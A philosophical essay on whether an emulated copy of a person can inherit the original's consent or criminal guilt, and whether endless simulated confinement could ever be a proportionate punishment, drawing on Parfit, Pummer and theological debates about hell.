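Suppose a woman signs a contract allowing a company to copy her and put the copy to work for a year, and the copy wakes up remembering the signature. The simplest case for holding the copy to the contract is that waking up as an emulation may be like waking up from a coma, and a coma doesn't cancel a person's earlier agreements. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make the coma comparison in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, and they tentatively hold that an emulation can constitute survival. They add that we already hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two instances of a digital mind could be more closely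 related than distant periods of a human life. A copy that starts running a second after the scan is far closer to the woman who signed than most people are to their earlier selves who took out a mortgage. The copy also has the reasons she had. If she signed to pay for her daughter's treatment, the copy loves the daughter too, and the company has already paid.

Whether the copy inherits the woman's consent depends largely on what she thought she was agreeing to. If she expected to walk out of the clinic and leave the work to the copy, then the copy remembers agreeing that someone else would do it. On Parfit's view she made a mistake, because she had as much reason to care about the copy's future as about her own. But a mistake about who will bear the burden undermines consent. The problem is smaller with a destructive scan, since she could not have expected to stay outside. It is worst in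 arrangements like Greta's, where the woman stays outside and the copy works for her, making her toast.

Even a fully informed signature doesn't by itself justify holding the copy after it asks to stop. People who join a drug trial may leave it halfway through, and someone who has agreed to an operation may change their mind on the trolley. If the copy inherited the woman's consent, it should also have inherited her power to withdraw it, and if it didn't, it never agreed. The operator would need to show that the woman could give up the right to withdraw in advance, on the copy's behalf, when the copy would have no way to leave.

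A copy that withdraws its consent might owe the company something for breaking the contract without the company having any right to keep it running in the workplace. In the same way, a person who breaks a contract to work usually owes money, but the employer can't lock them in the office. This is one reply to the objection that promises would be worthless if anybody who regretted one could claim to have withdrawn.

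Asking the copy for consent once it is awake would be better than relying on its memory of signing. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They also warn that such consent is not always enough, since a designer can engineer it, and one unusually compliant individual could copy itself many times and create a huge exploited underclass. An operator running emulations could get consent without designing anything, by scanning a thousand volunteers and keeping the most obliging, or by restarting the saved file whenever a copy changed its mind. Every copy still running would then sincerely say that it agreed. Bostrom and Shulman therefore recommend against creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

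A remembered agreement can be a reason to start a copy, especially if the original understood that she might find herself inside the environment, but it is a poor reason to keep a copy there when it objects. The police can't appeal to consent because Joe agreed to nothing, so they have to rely on guilt.

### Guilt for an act another body performed

Many people believe that nobody can deserve punishment for what someone else did. Pummer argues that this fails when people divide. He imagines that he has committed a murder and sincerely repented within a week. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that he still deserves punishment, even if it would benefit nobody. Most of his body is then destroyed in a crash, and a hospital transplants each half of his brain into a separate cloned body. He calls the two resulting people Lefty and Righty. If only one half had survived, he would have been that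 survivor and would have deserved punishment. It seems absurd that Lefty should escape punishment because Righty also survived.

Lefty might protest that someone else did the killing. Pummer replies that Lefty is the killer's *continuer*, meaning that he would have been the killer if Righty had not survived, and only a technicality in the logic of identity prevents him from being the killer. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues on different grounds that people can be responsible for actions they did not perform, even on a theory where each agent lasts only a few seconds. If so, the fact that another body did the killing isn't enough to clear Joe's copy.

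Whether Pummer's argument applies to an emulation depends on whether the copy would have been Joe if Joe had died in the scanner. If so, the copy is Joe's continuer, and Joe's survival looks like the same sort of technicality. But Joe's copy has none of his brain, whereas Lefty has half of the killer's. Someone who thinks a destructive scan simply kills the person can therefore accept Pummer's argument about Lefty and still regard the copy as a new person.

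Remembering a crime is not enough to make someone guilty either. In another of Pummer's cases, Angela commits a murder while Barbara innocently watches a sunset. A machine then alters Barbara's mind so that she has exactly Angela's memories of the killing and the same attitudes towards it. Pummer thinks Barbara deserves no punishment, because her state of mind has the wrong kind of cause. Joe's copy is a harder case because, unlike Barbara, he has no innocent past of his own, and his memory leads back to the killing through Joe's brain and an accurate scan. If guilt depends on psychological continuity, he is more like Lefty. If it depends on physical continuity, he is an innocent man convinced that he is a murderer, and his confession is evidence only against Joe.

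A copy made *before* the crime is a much easier case. If a clinic had scanned Joe a week before the killing, the copy would not remember killing anybody, and it would not be the continuer of anyone who had. Joe's later crime would be unusually good evidence that the copy would have done the same, but Roache (2014), in *More cyborg justice*, explains why such evidence isn't enough to justify punishment. A well-known study links maltreatment in childhood, combined with a certain genotype, to a higher risk of antisocial behaviour. Imprisoning every maltreated child with that genotype might reduce crime, but it would be abhorrent, because the children have done nothing wrong and the principle that punishment must be deserved protects them.

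The exception is a crime already planned at the time of the scan. Pummer considers a man who knows he is about to divide and intends one of his successors to rob a bank and the other to write a cheque to a malaria charity. The one who writes the cheque isn't guilty of the robbery, though he might deserve something because he continues the man who planned it. Similarly, a copy of Joe made after he had decided to kill could inherit guilt for the decision but not for the death.

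The copy in "White Christmas" comes from a scan made after the killing, so he could be guilty of it. Pummer and Parfit would drop the requirement that a person be identical to the offender to deserve punishment. On a psychological view without that requirement, the copy may deserve what Joe deserves. On a physical view, he deserves nothing. On the closest continuer theory, if guilt requires identity, the copy is innocent while Joe lives but would have been guilty had the scan killed Joe. The police could then make a copy guilty by choosing a scanner that kills the original, which seems a good reason to doubt that guilt depends on who else survives.

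A court would have to act without knowing which theory is true. Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, says that before punishing an upload we would need to be sure that scanning transfers the criminal rather than killing or merely copying him, and she seriously doubts that anyone will settle this well enough. Pummer discusses a related problem, in which people who deserve different sentences must be given the same one. He mentions William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, but he rejects giving *absolute* priority to the less guilty, since every punishment carries some risk of error and none would then be justified. But the doubt about Joe's copy is far greater than the ordinary risk of convicting the wrong man, and the police have little reason to risk punishing an innocent copy when Joe, whose guilt nobody doubts,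 is already in jail.

### One crime and many copies

Suppose copies do inherit guilt. Parfit asked whether, if a man sentenced to twenty years divides, each resulting person should serve twenty years or only ten. In general, if the wrong deserves punishment *D* and there are *n* continuers, each might deserve *D*, *D*/*n* or nothing. In the table, *D* is twenty years and the scan destroys the original.

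| Each copy deserves | With 2 copies | With 1,024 copies | Total for 1,024 copies | What the answer permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 20 years each | 20 years each | 20,480 years | an operator can increase the deserved total by making copies |
| *D*/*n* | 10 years each | about 7 days each | 20 years | a convict can shorten his sentence by having himself copied |
| nothing | none | none | none | a convict can escape punishment by having himself copied |

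Pummer argues for the first answer by considering what Lefty would deserve if only he had survived. He would deserve *D*, and how much he deserves can't depend on whether somebody else exists. So he still deserves *D* when Righty survives too, and the same reasoning applies to Righty. Dividing the punishment between them would let Lefty off half of it through luck. Luck can affect how much punishment somebody gets, but not how much he deserves. In Pummer's example, Satan would deserve no less punishment if he escaped into an impregnable bunker.

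The total punishment deserved then grows even though no one has done anything worse. Ten rounds of division produce 1,024 people and a total of 1,024*D* from one murder, and further rounds would increase the total without limit. Pummer accepts that some people will find this too hard to believe and may give up desert instead. Others might say that a greater total of deserved punishment normally requires more wrongdoing, but that division is an exception.

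The large total is less strange from the killer's point of view before he divides. If he learned that two successors would each serve twenty years, he should expect something about as bad as twenty years in prison, not forty, because neither successor will experience more than twenty. An outsider gets forty years only by adding the two sentences together, but that total still matters because two people are suffering.

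Merging causes a further problem. Angela now deserves twenty years for a planned murder and Barbara fifteen for an impulsive one, and the two fuse into a single person after a machine makes their minds match. Pummer argues that this person should get a sentence between the two, perhaps 17.5 years. He also argues that the sentence should be higher if a million people who each deserved twenty years fused with one who deserved fifteen. So if Angela first divided into a million copies and all of them then fused with Barbara, the merged person would deserve more than if Angela had never divided, even though nobody had committed another crime. Nobody knows whether emulations could merge, but the example suggests that we shouldn't treat copies of one murderer as separate murderers.

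The least bad position is probably to treat *D* as the most punishment each copy may receive, without requiring that every copy receive it. Lefty can't complain that his sentence is still twenty years even though Righty survived, but a court could decide that one sentence, served by one of them, is enough for one murder. Nor is the fact that a copy would deserve punishment a reason to make it, just as the fact that burglars deserve punishment is no reason to encourage burglary. Under all three answers, no single copy deserves more than *D*, so the police could not justify a longer sentence for the Joe in the house by making more copies of him.

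### Whether desert fades with time

Even if a copy began with all of Joe's guilt, the passage of time might justify a shorter sentence. Parfit (1973) distinguishes two psychological relations. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an event or still having an intention formed at the time, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of such links and is all or nothing. A man of eighty who remembers nothing of being twenty still has continuity of memory with his younger self if, on every day in between, he remembered the day before. Parfit compares continuity to being related to someone and connectedness to being closely related.

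Parfit later argued that a convict deserves less punishment the less closely he is connected to himself at the time of the crime, and may deserve none if the connections are very weak. Roache goes further in an interview quoted in Corrections1's *Punishing inmates with eternal life in 'artificial hell'*. A body that lives for a thousand years might hold "a succession of persons", so a prisoner who committed a crime at 40 could be someone else at 940. Keeping that prisoner locked up would then mean punishing an innocent person for someone else's crime, whereas Parfit's argument reduces the sentence gradually.

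As a rough example of such a limit, suppose that a prisoner loses half of the remaining connection every twenty years of subjective time, and that each year of confinement is deserved only in proportion to the connection left. The deserved part of an endless sentence then approaches a total of about 29 years. At the officer's setting, the first twenty years pass in 1.2 seconds. The twenty-year figure is invented, but any steady rate of fading gives a finite total. If the connection instead levelled off at a tenth of its original strength, the deserved part would grow by a tenth of a year every year, without limit. For Joe's copy, the house and the song might keep the memory from fading completely.

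Confinement reduces the punishment a prisoner deserves only by changing him. If the police stored the file for a century before starting it, the copy would wake as closely connected to the crime as Joe was on the day of the scan. The real Joe might have become a different sort of man over forty years. On Parfit's view, the copy could then deserve more punishment than the person who did the killing.

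One way to reject the limit is to hold that desert follows continuity, so that someone linked to the crime by an unbroken chain of remembered days is still fully guilty after a thousand years. Another is to deny that a change of character is enough to remove desert, since Pummer's killer is supposed to deserve punishment even though he has repented and become virtuous. *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment* explains that Parfit himself rejected desert entirely in *On What Matters*, because he thought nobody has the kind of free will it requires. Believers in desert needn't go that far. *D. Parfit’s Reductionism’s Challenges to Criminal Law Theories* argues that the main theories of criminal law can accept that identity comes in degrees without giving up their core principles.

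Douglas (2019), in *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past*, accepts for the sake of argument that desert fades with time, but looks for another reason to punish old offenders. A man of eighty may no longer deserve to suffer for what he did at twenty, but if he has never done enough to put it right, he has been doing wrong ever since and may deserve punishment for that. Douglas had set out this idea earlier, in a discussion of Oskar Gröning, who served in the SS at Auschwitz. It works much less well for a copy in an inescapable environment. Joe's copy can't compensate the family or apologise to anyone, and he has already confessed, which was the only useful thing he could do. The operator can't fairly punish him for failing to make amends that the operator prevents him from making.

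An operator might try to avoid the limit by holding the copy's memory fixed, for example by restoring the saved file every evening so that each morning's prisoner is as close to the crime as the first. But each prisoner then descends directly from the scan, not from the previous day's prisoner. They are like Lefty and Righty, except that they live one after the other. The operator has therefore made a series of copies that live for one day each, and must again decide how to divide *D* among them. If each deserves *D* regardless of the others, the punishment can go on forever. But it would be very odd if erasing a man's memory of his sentence meant that he had to serve it again, and the operator shouldn't gain a right to punish by deleting the record of punishment already given.

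A subtler method would let the copy remember its imprisonment while the operator kept refreshing its memory of the crime and reversing any change in its character. The connection would stay strong only because the operator kept rebuilding it, much as the machine built Barbara's memories of a murder, though the copy's memory did originally come from the killing. If desert fades because people change, an operator who prevents the change has no better claim to continue the punishment than one who allows it. Similarly, a prison governor who drugged inmates to stop them from growing up could not cite their immaturity as a reason to keep them longer.

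## Whether a finite wrong can deserve endless punishment

Even if Joe's copy has inherited all of Joe's guilt and none of it fades, the officer needs a reason to think that two deaths deserve endless punishment. The fullest debate about this concerns hell, because Judaism, Christianity and Islam have traditionally taught that God punishes the wicked there forever. *Hell and the God of Justice* (Adams 1975) describes the predominant Christian version as everlasting torment, with no hope of escape, as punishment for what people did before the day of judgment. The copy's punishment is similar, except that God does not impose it.

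The usual objection is that such a punishment is out of proportion to the wrong:

1. A punishment is just only if it is no worse than the wrong deserves.
2. Every wrong that a human being commits in a lifetime is finitely serious.
3. A finitely serious wrong deserves only a finite amount of punishment.
4. Endless suffering is an infinite amount of punishment.
5. Therefore, endless suffering is never a just punishment for what a human being did in a lifetime.

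The medieval Muslim theologians Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya raised a very similar problem. *The fairness of Hell* (2019) names Adams, Stephen Kershnar and David Lewis as recent philosophers who press the objection. Defenders of hell mostly deny premise 2, or argue that the punishment also covers wrongs committed after death. Cain (2010), in *Why I Am Unconvinced by Arguments against the Existence of Hell*, instead doubts premise 4, because endless suffering might still add up to a finite total.

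Premise 4 matters less when the punisher is human. No computer runs forever, so the copy's total suffering will be finite whatever the officer intends. But if the wrong deserves only finite punishment, any confinement that lasts long enough will exceed it. If the two deaths deserve fifty years, the copy will have served 28,800 times that sentence by the end of the first day at the officer's setting.

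A supporter of the death penalty might object that we can't compare punishments by adding up years of suffering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* points out that people usually consider execution a more serious punishment than life imprisonment, even though it may involve very little suffering. So if Joe deserves to die, endless confinement might seem lenient. But prisoners who prefer a life sentence to death presumably do so because their lives still contain something worth having. People also consider some fates worse than death, and a million years alone with one Christmas song could well be one of them.

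### Wrongs against a being of infinite worth

Anselm, archbishop of Canterbury around 1100, denied premise 2. Thomas Aquinas and the American preacher Jonathan Edwards later defended similar views. All three held that a wrong is more serious when it offends a greater being, so any sin against an infinitely great God is infinitely serious.

*Hell for a Single Sin* (Dirks, 2022) defends an argument from Anselm. To sin is to withhold obedience that we owe to God. To make up for it, we would have to give God something that we didn't already owe him and that is worth more than what we withheld. Anselm asks Boso, his partner in the dialogue, to imagine that God has forbidden him to look in a certain direction. Boso agrees that nothing could justify looking, not even saving the whole of creation or infinitely many worlds. This tiny duty therefore outweighs everything that exists, so nobody who breaks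 it has anything valuable enough to repay God. Dirks adds a principle from L. B. Hartman, another defender of hell, that the guilt of breaking an obligation is equal to the obligation, and concludes that a single small sin deserves an infinite punishment.

Critics object that Anselm relied on feudal custom, in which the penalty for a crime varied with the victim's rank. Dirks answers that the argument concerns what creatures owe their creator and does not depend on feudal ideas about honour. He adds that medieval courts sometimes punished people of high rank more heavily than commoners for the same offence.

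Hartman's principle is the weak step, because someone can think that a duty has no exceptions without thinking that every breach of it is infinitely bad. Many people believe we must never torture a child, even to save a city, but would still give a torturer a finite sentence. A man who looked in the forbidden direction because he believed it would save the world would also be less guilty than one who did so out of contempt for God, although both broke the same duty. Boso's answers therefore show at most how strong the duty is, not that breaking it is infinitely bad.

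The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument based on the victim's status. Other things being equal, a crime is more serious the higher the status of its victim, which would explain why killing a person is worse than killing a neighbour's dog. On this view, God's status is infinitely high, and every sin is also a crime against him because everyone is precious to him and depends on him, much as harming a baby wrongs its mother. So every sin is infinitely serious and deserves an infinitely serious punishment.

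This conclusion follows only if seriousness rises without limit as status rises, and it might not. Suppose that the seriousness of killing a being of status *s* is 100 × *s*/(*s* + 1). The seriousness is then 50 for a victim of status 1, 90 for status 9, and 99 for status 99. A higher status always makes the crime worse, but its seriousness never reaches 100. The comparison between people and dogs gives us no reason to prefer a scale without a limit.

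It is also unclear whether status matters when the harm is indirect. Killing a saint's best friend seems no worse than killing a criminal's best friend. A defender of the argument can answer that saints and criminals are both human, and that only differences between *kinds* of being count. That answer may save the argument as it applies to wrongs against God, but a human court could not use it, because the victims in its cases are all human.

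| Premise | If God punishes | If a human court punishes |
|---|---|---|
| A crime is more serious the higher its victim's status | disputed, and needs a scale with no ceiling | makes no difference between human victims |
| The victim's status is infinite | follows from God's perfection | true only if every human being has infinite worth |
| Every wrong is a crime against God | plausible if everyone depends on God | gives the court no authority to punish on God's behalf |
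| More serious crimes deserve more serious punishments | widely accepted | widely accepted |

If every human being's infinite worth makes murder serious enough to deserve endless punishment, it also makes a punch infinitely serious, since the victim has the same worth. If the copy is a person, the same reasoning makes it infinitely serious to punish him by mistake or for a day too long, so the police would have a very strong reason not to risk it.

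Other objections concern the offender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, most people who believe in retribution think that guilt depends at least partly on facts about the wrongdoer. If a young man with schizophrenia kills his mother because he believes she is an alien who has devoured his real mother, he may need treatment, but he doesn't deserve punishment, even though her worth is the same as any other victim's. For Adams, a crucial question is how a finite being, acting amid ambiguity and ignorance, could ever deserve an infinite penalty. Similarly, Joe killed the man himself, whereas the girl died because he left her alone, and we might blame him differently for the two deaths without thinking that either life was worth less.

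Defenders of hell sometimes concede that a sinner's guilt depends partly on knowledge. Many followers of Augustine say that Adam's sin was especially bad because he enjoyed great happiness and a clear vision of God. If so, people without those advantages are less guilty when they sin, and their guilt can't depend only on God's greatness.

Augustine also held that babies are born guilty of Adam's sin, since all of humanity was "in" Adam when he sinned. Most retributivists reject inherited guilt. The copy's guilt is easier to defend than a baby's, because his memories and character come directly from the man who did the killing, while a baby has no memory of Adam's sin.

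If the smallest sin deserves endless misery, it also becomes hard to give worse sinners a worse punishment. A king who executed jaywalkers as well as murderers would be unjust, even if he executed the jaywalkers more gently. Some theologians reply that hell has milder and harsher regions. This would let God punish worse sinners more harshly, but even the mildest region would eventually be too severe for a small sin. Suppose a jaywalker's endless punishment is only a thousandth as bad per year as prison. If we can add suffering up over time, after 50,000 years he will have suffered as much as someone who spent fifty years in prison, and the total will keep growing.

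The Victorian writer George MacDonald made a more radical objection, that suffering "weighs nothing at all against sin". Punishment doesn't repair what the wrongdoer broke or bring a murder victim back to life. MacDonald thought that justice requires repentance, forgiveness and the repair of the harm, and that God can provide all of these because he can raise the dead. Retributivists will answer that punishment was never supposed to repair anything. But Anselm treats sin as a debt, and on that view the debt is infinite. After any number of years of punishment, the sinner has paid only a finite part of it, so he still owes as much as he did at the start and justice is no closer to being satisfied.

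Finally, someone may deserve a punishment that nobody is obliged to inflict. Adams points out that the case for hell also requires the premise that a just person never treats anyone better than they deserve. Otherwise God could rescue the damned. The premise is awkward for Christians, who believe that God forgives some sinners who deserve hell. Human courts reject it whenever they show mercy, so even if Joe were proved to deserve endless punishment, the officer would still be free to switch off the machine.

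### Wrongs committed during the sentence

Another reply is to accept the proportionality argument but add that people in hell go on sinning. Each new sin extends the sentence, so it never ends, even though no single sin deserves more than a finite term. Himma (2003), in *Eternally incorrigible*, calls this the continuing-sin response. He argues that whether hell is disproportionate, and whether this response solves the problem, both depend on what the suffering there is like.

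Different accounts of hell suggest why that might be so. Augustine thought that the damned burn without being consumed and are tortured by a repentance that comes too late. If their repentance is genuine, it is hard to see what new sins would extend their sentence. On a milder account, the damned are self-obsessed and vicious, and although part of them would like to leave, they prefer to stay as they are. The reply seems to work better here, because they do go on sinning. But they suffer mainly from their own characters, and not badly enough to want to change, so their punishment looked less disproportionate to begin with and there was less need for the reply.

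A simple calculation shows how much new wrongdoing an endless sentence requires. Suppose that the original wrong deserves *S* years, and that for each year in confinement the prisoner does enough wrong to deserve another *r* years. After *t* years:

remaining sentence = *S* − *t* + *rt* = *S* − (1 − *r*)*t*

If *r* is less than 1, the prisoner gets out after *S*/(1 − *r*) years. If *r* is 1 or more, he never does. For an original sentence of twenty years:

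| New sentence earned per year served | Still owed after 10 years | Still owed after 100 years | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 years | nothing | after 20 years |
| 6 months | 15 years | nothing | after 40 years |
| 0.9 years | 19 years | 10 years | after 200 years |
| 1 year | 20 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 years | 21 years | 30 years | never |

"Never" is true here only if the prisoner never improves. Suppose he earns 1.1 years of punishment annually for a million years, and then reforms enough to earn only six months a year. At that point he owes 100,020 years, but he will have served them all after another 200,040. So the reply can justify extending a sentence as new wrongs occur, but it can't justify an endless sentence on the first day unless the judge knows that the prisoner will never improve. God might know this, but the officer in "White Christmas" doesn't, and he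 isn't watching for new wrongs that would justify extending the sentence.

The rate of new wrongs needed also rises with the harshness of the confinement. If a year in hell is ten times as bad as a year in prison, it uses up ten years of an ordinary prison sentence. For the prisoner to deserve to stay forever, each year's new wrongs must merit another ten years in prison.

Joe's copy has very little opportunity to do further wrong, because nobody else is in the house for him to harm. He may hate the police, but courts punish people for what they do, not for hateful thoughts. Even if his thoughts earned him a hundredth of a year for every year served, a twenty-year sentence would become 20.2 years, which adds about a hundredth of a second on the officer's clock. A theologian can count hatred of God as a serious sin in itself. But if its seriousness comes from God's infinite worth, the first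 sin was enough to justify hell, and the continuing-sin response is unnecessary.

The confinement may also cause the new wrongs. A prisoner who attacks a guard can fairly receive extra time, provided he could have held back. But if the guards had kept him awake for a month and he attacked one of them in a delirium, they would deserve much of the blame. A human mind left alone for a few thousand years might well be in a worse state. The operator also chooses the isolation, the song and the speed, and could make conditions bad enough to push almost anyone's rate above 1. It would be absurd for crueller treatment to give an operator a stronger claim to keep his prisoner.

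Some defenders of hell reply that the damned are to blame for losing the ability to do better. The philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks people can make an irrevocable choice of character, after which they will never again want the good they have missed. We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash, even if he was too drunk to steer, because he chose to drink and drive. But this reply bases the guilt on a choice made in life, and the proportionality argument applies to that choice too. The choice could deserve an endless penalty only if the endless wrongdoing that followed made it infinitely serious, and it is hard to blame someone for that wrongdoing unless they could have foreseen it. Joe presumably did not foresee an eternity of wrongdoing when he killed his fiancée's father.

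Cain suggests that some punishment may be "natural" rather than something God inflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, the unjust person's soul is in chaos because passion has overthrown reason. If people are miserable because of a disorder in their own will, and they go on embracing it, Cain doubts that God treats them unjustly by leaving them immortal. It also isn't clearly unjust for them to miss heaven if nobody has a right to it. But he is inclined to agree that an infinite experience of torment in flames would be unjust. The copy's punishment is much closer to that torment. An officer chose the house, set the clock and put the song on, so the copy's misery doesn't come naturally from being a murderer. He has also lost ordinary freedom and company, which people normally have a right to.

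### Prisoners who grow worse without end

Golding, in *Making Sense of Hell* (2021), thinks Anselm's reply carries some weight but gives little intuitive relief. One reason is that Christians believe Christ atoned for human sins in a limited time and a limited human body. Golding says that even if Christ's divine nature made that atonement infinite, this wouldn't explain why a limited sin deserves an eternal punishment. He also reports the theologian David Bentley Hart's objection that it is monstrous to assign guilt without regard to the wrongdoer's capacities and knowledge.

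Golding answers that people in hell keep sinning, in worse and worse ways, and therefore remain guilty. On his view, all the goodness in a person comes from God, and during life God's grace restrains even very bad people. He imagines a child abuser who still buys his mother flowers on Mother's Day. In hell God withdraws everything except what the man needs to exist, so he loses even that decent impulse, and his own mother would say that he is not her son. Because God's goodness is infinite, the damned grow worse forever without reaching a lowest point.

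In the calculation above, this keeps *r* high by making the prisoner increasingly wicked. But God causes the decline by withdrawing his grace. Suppose a prison stopped giving an inmate the medicine that controlled his rages, then lengthened his sentence each time he had one. Golding could answer that grace is a gift God owes to nobody. A state owes its prisoners medicine, so it couldn't give this answer, and neither could an operator who let a copy's mind deteriorate.

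Golding says that we should stop picturing a misled but kindly Buddhist in hell, because everything kind in her will be gone and only "a repugnant distillation of evil" will remain. But she becomes like this only after God has condemned her, so it can't justify condemning her. The justification would have to be what she did in life, which leaves open whether a finite wrong can deserve endless punishment.

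Golding also needs the person in hell to be the one who sinned on earth, yet so different that her family won't grieve for her. He calls the damned "less-than-human" but says they are still the same people. If Parfit is right that desert weakens as psychological connections weaken, losing everything her mother loved in her would reduce her guilt for her earthly sins. Her later sins would still be her own, provided there was still somebody to commit them. Golding quotes C. S. Lewis's warning about a habitual grumbler who finally disappears, leaving only the grumble "going on forever like a machine". In that case, nobody would remain who could be guilty of anything.

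Dirks, who otherwise admires Golding's article, rejects the endless decline. He argues that the New Testament describes a final judgment on what people did "in the body", so the sentence can't depend on what they do afterwards. He also thinks an endless increase in sin would make hell harder to defend, because the worst crimes on earth are already almost unbearable to contemplate, and it is difficult to see why a good God would let them multiply forever. The theologian Henri Blocher concludes that the damned don't sin at all. Dirks thinks this goes too far, because they would still refuse to love God, but he suggests that their sin never increases and harms nobody else.

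Dirks thinks none of this affects whether hell is just, because one sin is enough to deserve it. Adam and Eve broke a light and almost arbitrary rule about a single fruit, and the whole human race was condemned. Jesus said that anyone who leads a child into sin would be better off drowned with a millstone around his neck, which Dirks takes to mean that death would be too mild a punishment. King David, after wronging Bathsheba and having her husband killed, told God that he had sinned against God alone. Dirks reads this as an exaggeration that shows how much worse it is to offend God than to offend people.

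These passages matter to someone who accepts the Bible as an authority on justice, but they describe what God does without explaining why it is fair. Dirks relies on Anselm for the explanation, so his argument depends on the step from an overriding duty to infinite guilt. His position also can't guide a human court, because if every sin deserves the same endless punishment, any lie the officer has ever told makes him as deserving of it as Joe.

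### A sharp line through a smooth scale

Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, raises a problem that doesn't depend on how much any particular sinner deserves. He considers a "binary" afterlife, in which everyone ends up in either heaven or hell, hell is far worse than heaven, some people go to each, and God controls who goes where. Suppose ten thousand people stand in a line from worst to best, each only very slightly better than the one before in whatever respects matter to justice. If some go to heaven and others to hell, somewhere in the line two neighbours who are almost exactly alike will have opposite fates, one endless joy and the other endless misery. Sider thinks justice forbids treating such similar people so differently.

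Purgatory doesn't remove the problem if everyone in it eventually reaches heaven. Sider's argument doesn't apply to a *continuous* afterlife, in which people's fates vary as gradually as their lives did.

Human courts also draw sharp lines. Of two nearly identical killings, one may be ruled murder and the other manslaughter, and one killer may serve several more years. We tolerate this partly because judges need rules and partly because the difference in punishment is limited. If murder brought endless confinement and manslaughter fifteen years, a tiny difference in intention could make one sentence infinitely longer than the other.

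A state could try to avoid the jump by making sentences rise smoothly with the seriousness of the crime, but crimes just short of the worst would then bring extremely long sentences. Let *s* measure seriousness, with 1 as the worst possible, and set the sentence at 1/(1 − *s*) years. A crime of seriousness 0.9 brings ten years, one of 0.99 brings a hundred, and one of 0.999999 brings a million. Only the worst possible crime brings an endless sentence. Fast emulation would make a million-year sentence possible, but the proportionality argument already counts against it.

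Almeida (2008), in *On Vague Eschatology*, denies that justice always requires similar treatment for people in nearly the same moral state. One of them might be beyond redemption while the other is not, and God could then justly send only the first to hell. Being beyond redemption is a relevant difference if it means that nothing could ever make the person good. Still, if a very small change in character can put someone beyond redemption, it seems harsh to let their eternal fate depend on that change, particularly when it was partly a matter of luck.

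Adding further outcomes may not help either. In *Hell, Heaven, Neither, or Both*, Joaquin (2019) explores three ways of denying that the afterlife is binary and argues that a new version of Sider's puzzle might defeat them all. For example, if people in the middle went to neither heaven nor hell, one line would separate them from hell and another from heaven. Two very similar people on either side of a line would still have very different fates.

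*The fairness of Hell* tries to answer both Sider and the proportionality objection with a theory of punishment in which a wrongdoer's debt, and so his punishment, lasts until he reforms and is reconciled with those he wronged. Someone who is defiant forever is therefore punished forever, even if his original sin was finite and no worse than that of a penitent person in heaven. The article compares this to refusing parole to a prisoner who shows no remorse, and it appeals to God's foreknowledge of who will remain defiant.

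Repentance gives God a better reason to separate two similar sinners than a tiny difference in their crimes does. But repentance also comes in degrees, so Sider could rank people by how sorry they are or how close they come to reforming. The comparison with parole is also weaker than it looks. Parole normally releases a prisoner before the end of the sentence, and a burglar who has served a fixed term goes free even if he is unrepentant. A court would need a different reason to hold him longer, such as the danger he poses to other people, and a copy alone in a simulated house poses no such danger.

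A human parole board can't know in advance whether a prisoner will ever reform. It can find that he hasn't reformed yet, but it has to review his case again later, and the officer who left for Christmas arranged no such review for Joe's copy. The copy also could never be reconciled with the two people Joe wronged, because both were dead.

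## How much suffering an endless confinement contains

The proportionality argument assumes that endless suffering must add up to an infinite amount. Pruss (2007), in *Is eternal suffering in hell infinite?*, argues that the total could stay finite if the pain faded fast enough, or if the sufferer's experience of time slowed down enough. He claims only that everlasting suffering need not be infinite, not that hell is actually like this. The same mathematics applies to a copy in an inescapable environment, where an operator might control both the pain and the speed at which the copy runs.

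### Pain that fades and pain that grows

Suppose that the copy's suffering starts at an intensity of 10 units a year. If it stays there, the total grows by 10 every year and eventually passes every limit. In Pruss's first argument, the intensity falls exponentially. After *t* years:

intensity = *s*₀ × exp(−λ*t*)

total so far = (*s*₀/λ) × (1 − exp(−λ*t*))

Here *s*₀ is the starting intensity and λ is the rate of fading. The total approaches *s*₀/λ but never exceeds it. If the intensity halves every ten years, λ is about 0.069 and the limit is about 144 units, which equals a little over fourteen years of suffering at the starting intensity. Cain (2002) had already made the point in *On the problem of hell* with the example of a headache that is half as bad each day as the day before. Over all of time, the total pain is twice that of the first day.

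But suffering can fade toward zero and still add up to an infinite total. Suppose that the intensity is *s*₀/(1 + *t*). This curve drops much faster at first, to less than 1 unit a year after ten years, when the exponential curve is still at 5. It then falls more slowly, and after about 59 years it is the higher of the two. Its total after *t* years is *s*₀ × ln(1 + *t*), which has no limit. The total takes about 1.8 million years to pass 144 units, or some 31 hours on the officer's clock in "White Christmas". Reaching twice that amount takes 3.4 trillion years, but an endless confinement would last that long.

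It would be hard to tell in advance which kind of curve a copy was on. If the intensity fell as 1/(1 + *t*)^1.1 instead of 1/(1 + *t*), the total would never exceed 100 units. After a century it would be 37 units, compared with 46 for the slower decline, and an operator who had watched the copy throughout might not be able to say whether its total suffering had a limit.

The intensity might also rise. Golding calls the endless decline of the damned "asymptotic". He is writing about goodness, not measured pain, but if misery grows as goodness declines, it should approach an upper limit, since the damned keep the little goodness they need to exist. In the table, misery starts at 10 units a year and approaches 20, closing half the remaining gap every ten years.

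| Years served | Total if intensity halves every ten years | Total if intensity falls as 1/(1 + *t*) | Total if intensity rises towards 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 24 | 128 |
| 100 | 144 | 46 | 1,856 |
| 1 million | 144 | 138 | about 20 million |
| 1 billion | 144 | 207 | about 20 billion |
| Limit | about 144 | none | none |

So calling a harm asymptotic isn't very informative without saying what approaches a limit. The intensity approaches a limit in every column, but the total does so only in the first.

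Pruss sees a weakness in his first argument, because total suffering isn't just the sum of what someone feels from moment to moment. Boredom, dread of the future and hopelessness also count. Dread is arguably felt from moment to moment too, and so only changes the shape of the curve, but such a change can make the total unlimited. If hopelessness adds a constant tenth of a unit a year, a hundredth of the starting intensity, it adds another 144 units in about 1,440 years, and the total grows without limit. A copy that knew its pain was halving every decade would have less and less pain to dread, but no such reason to become less hopeless about getting out.

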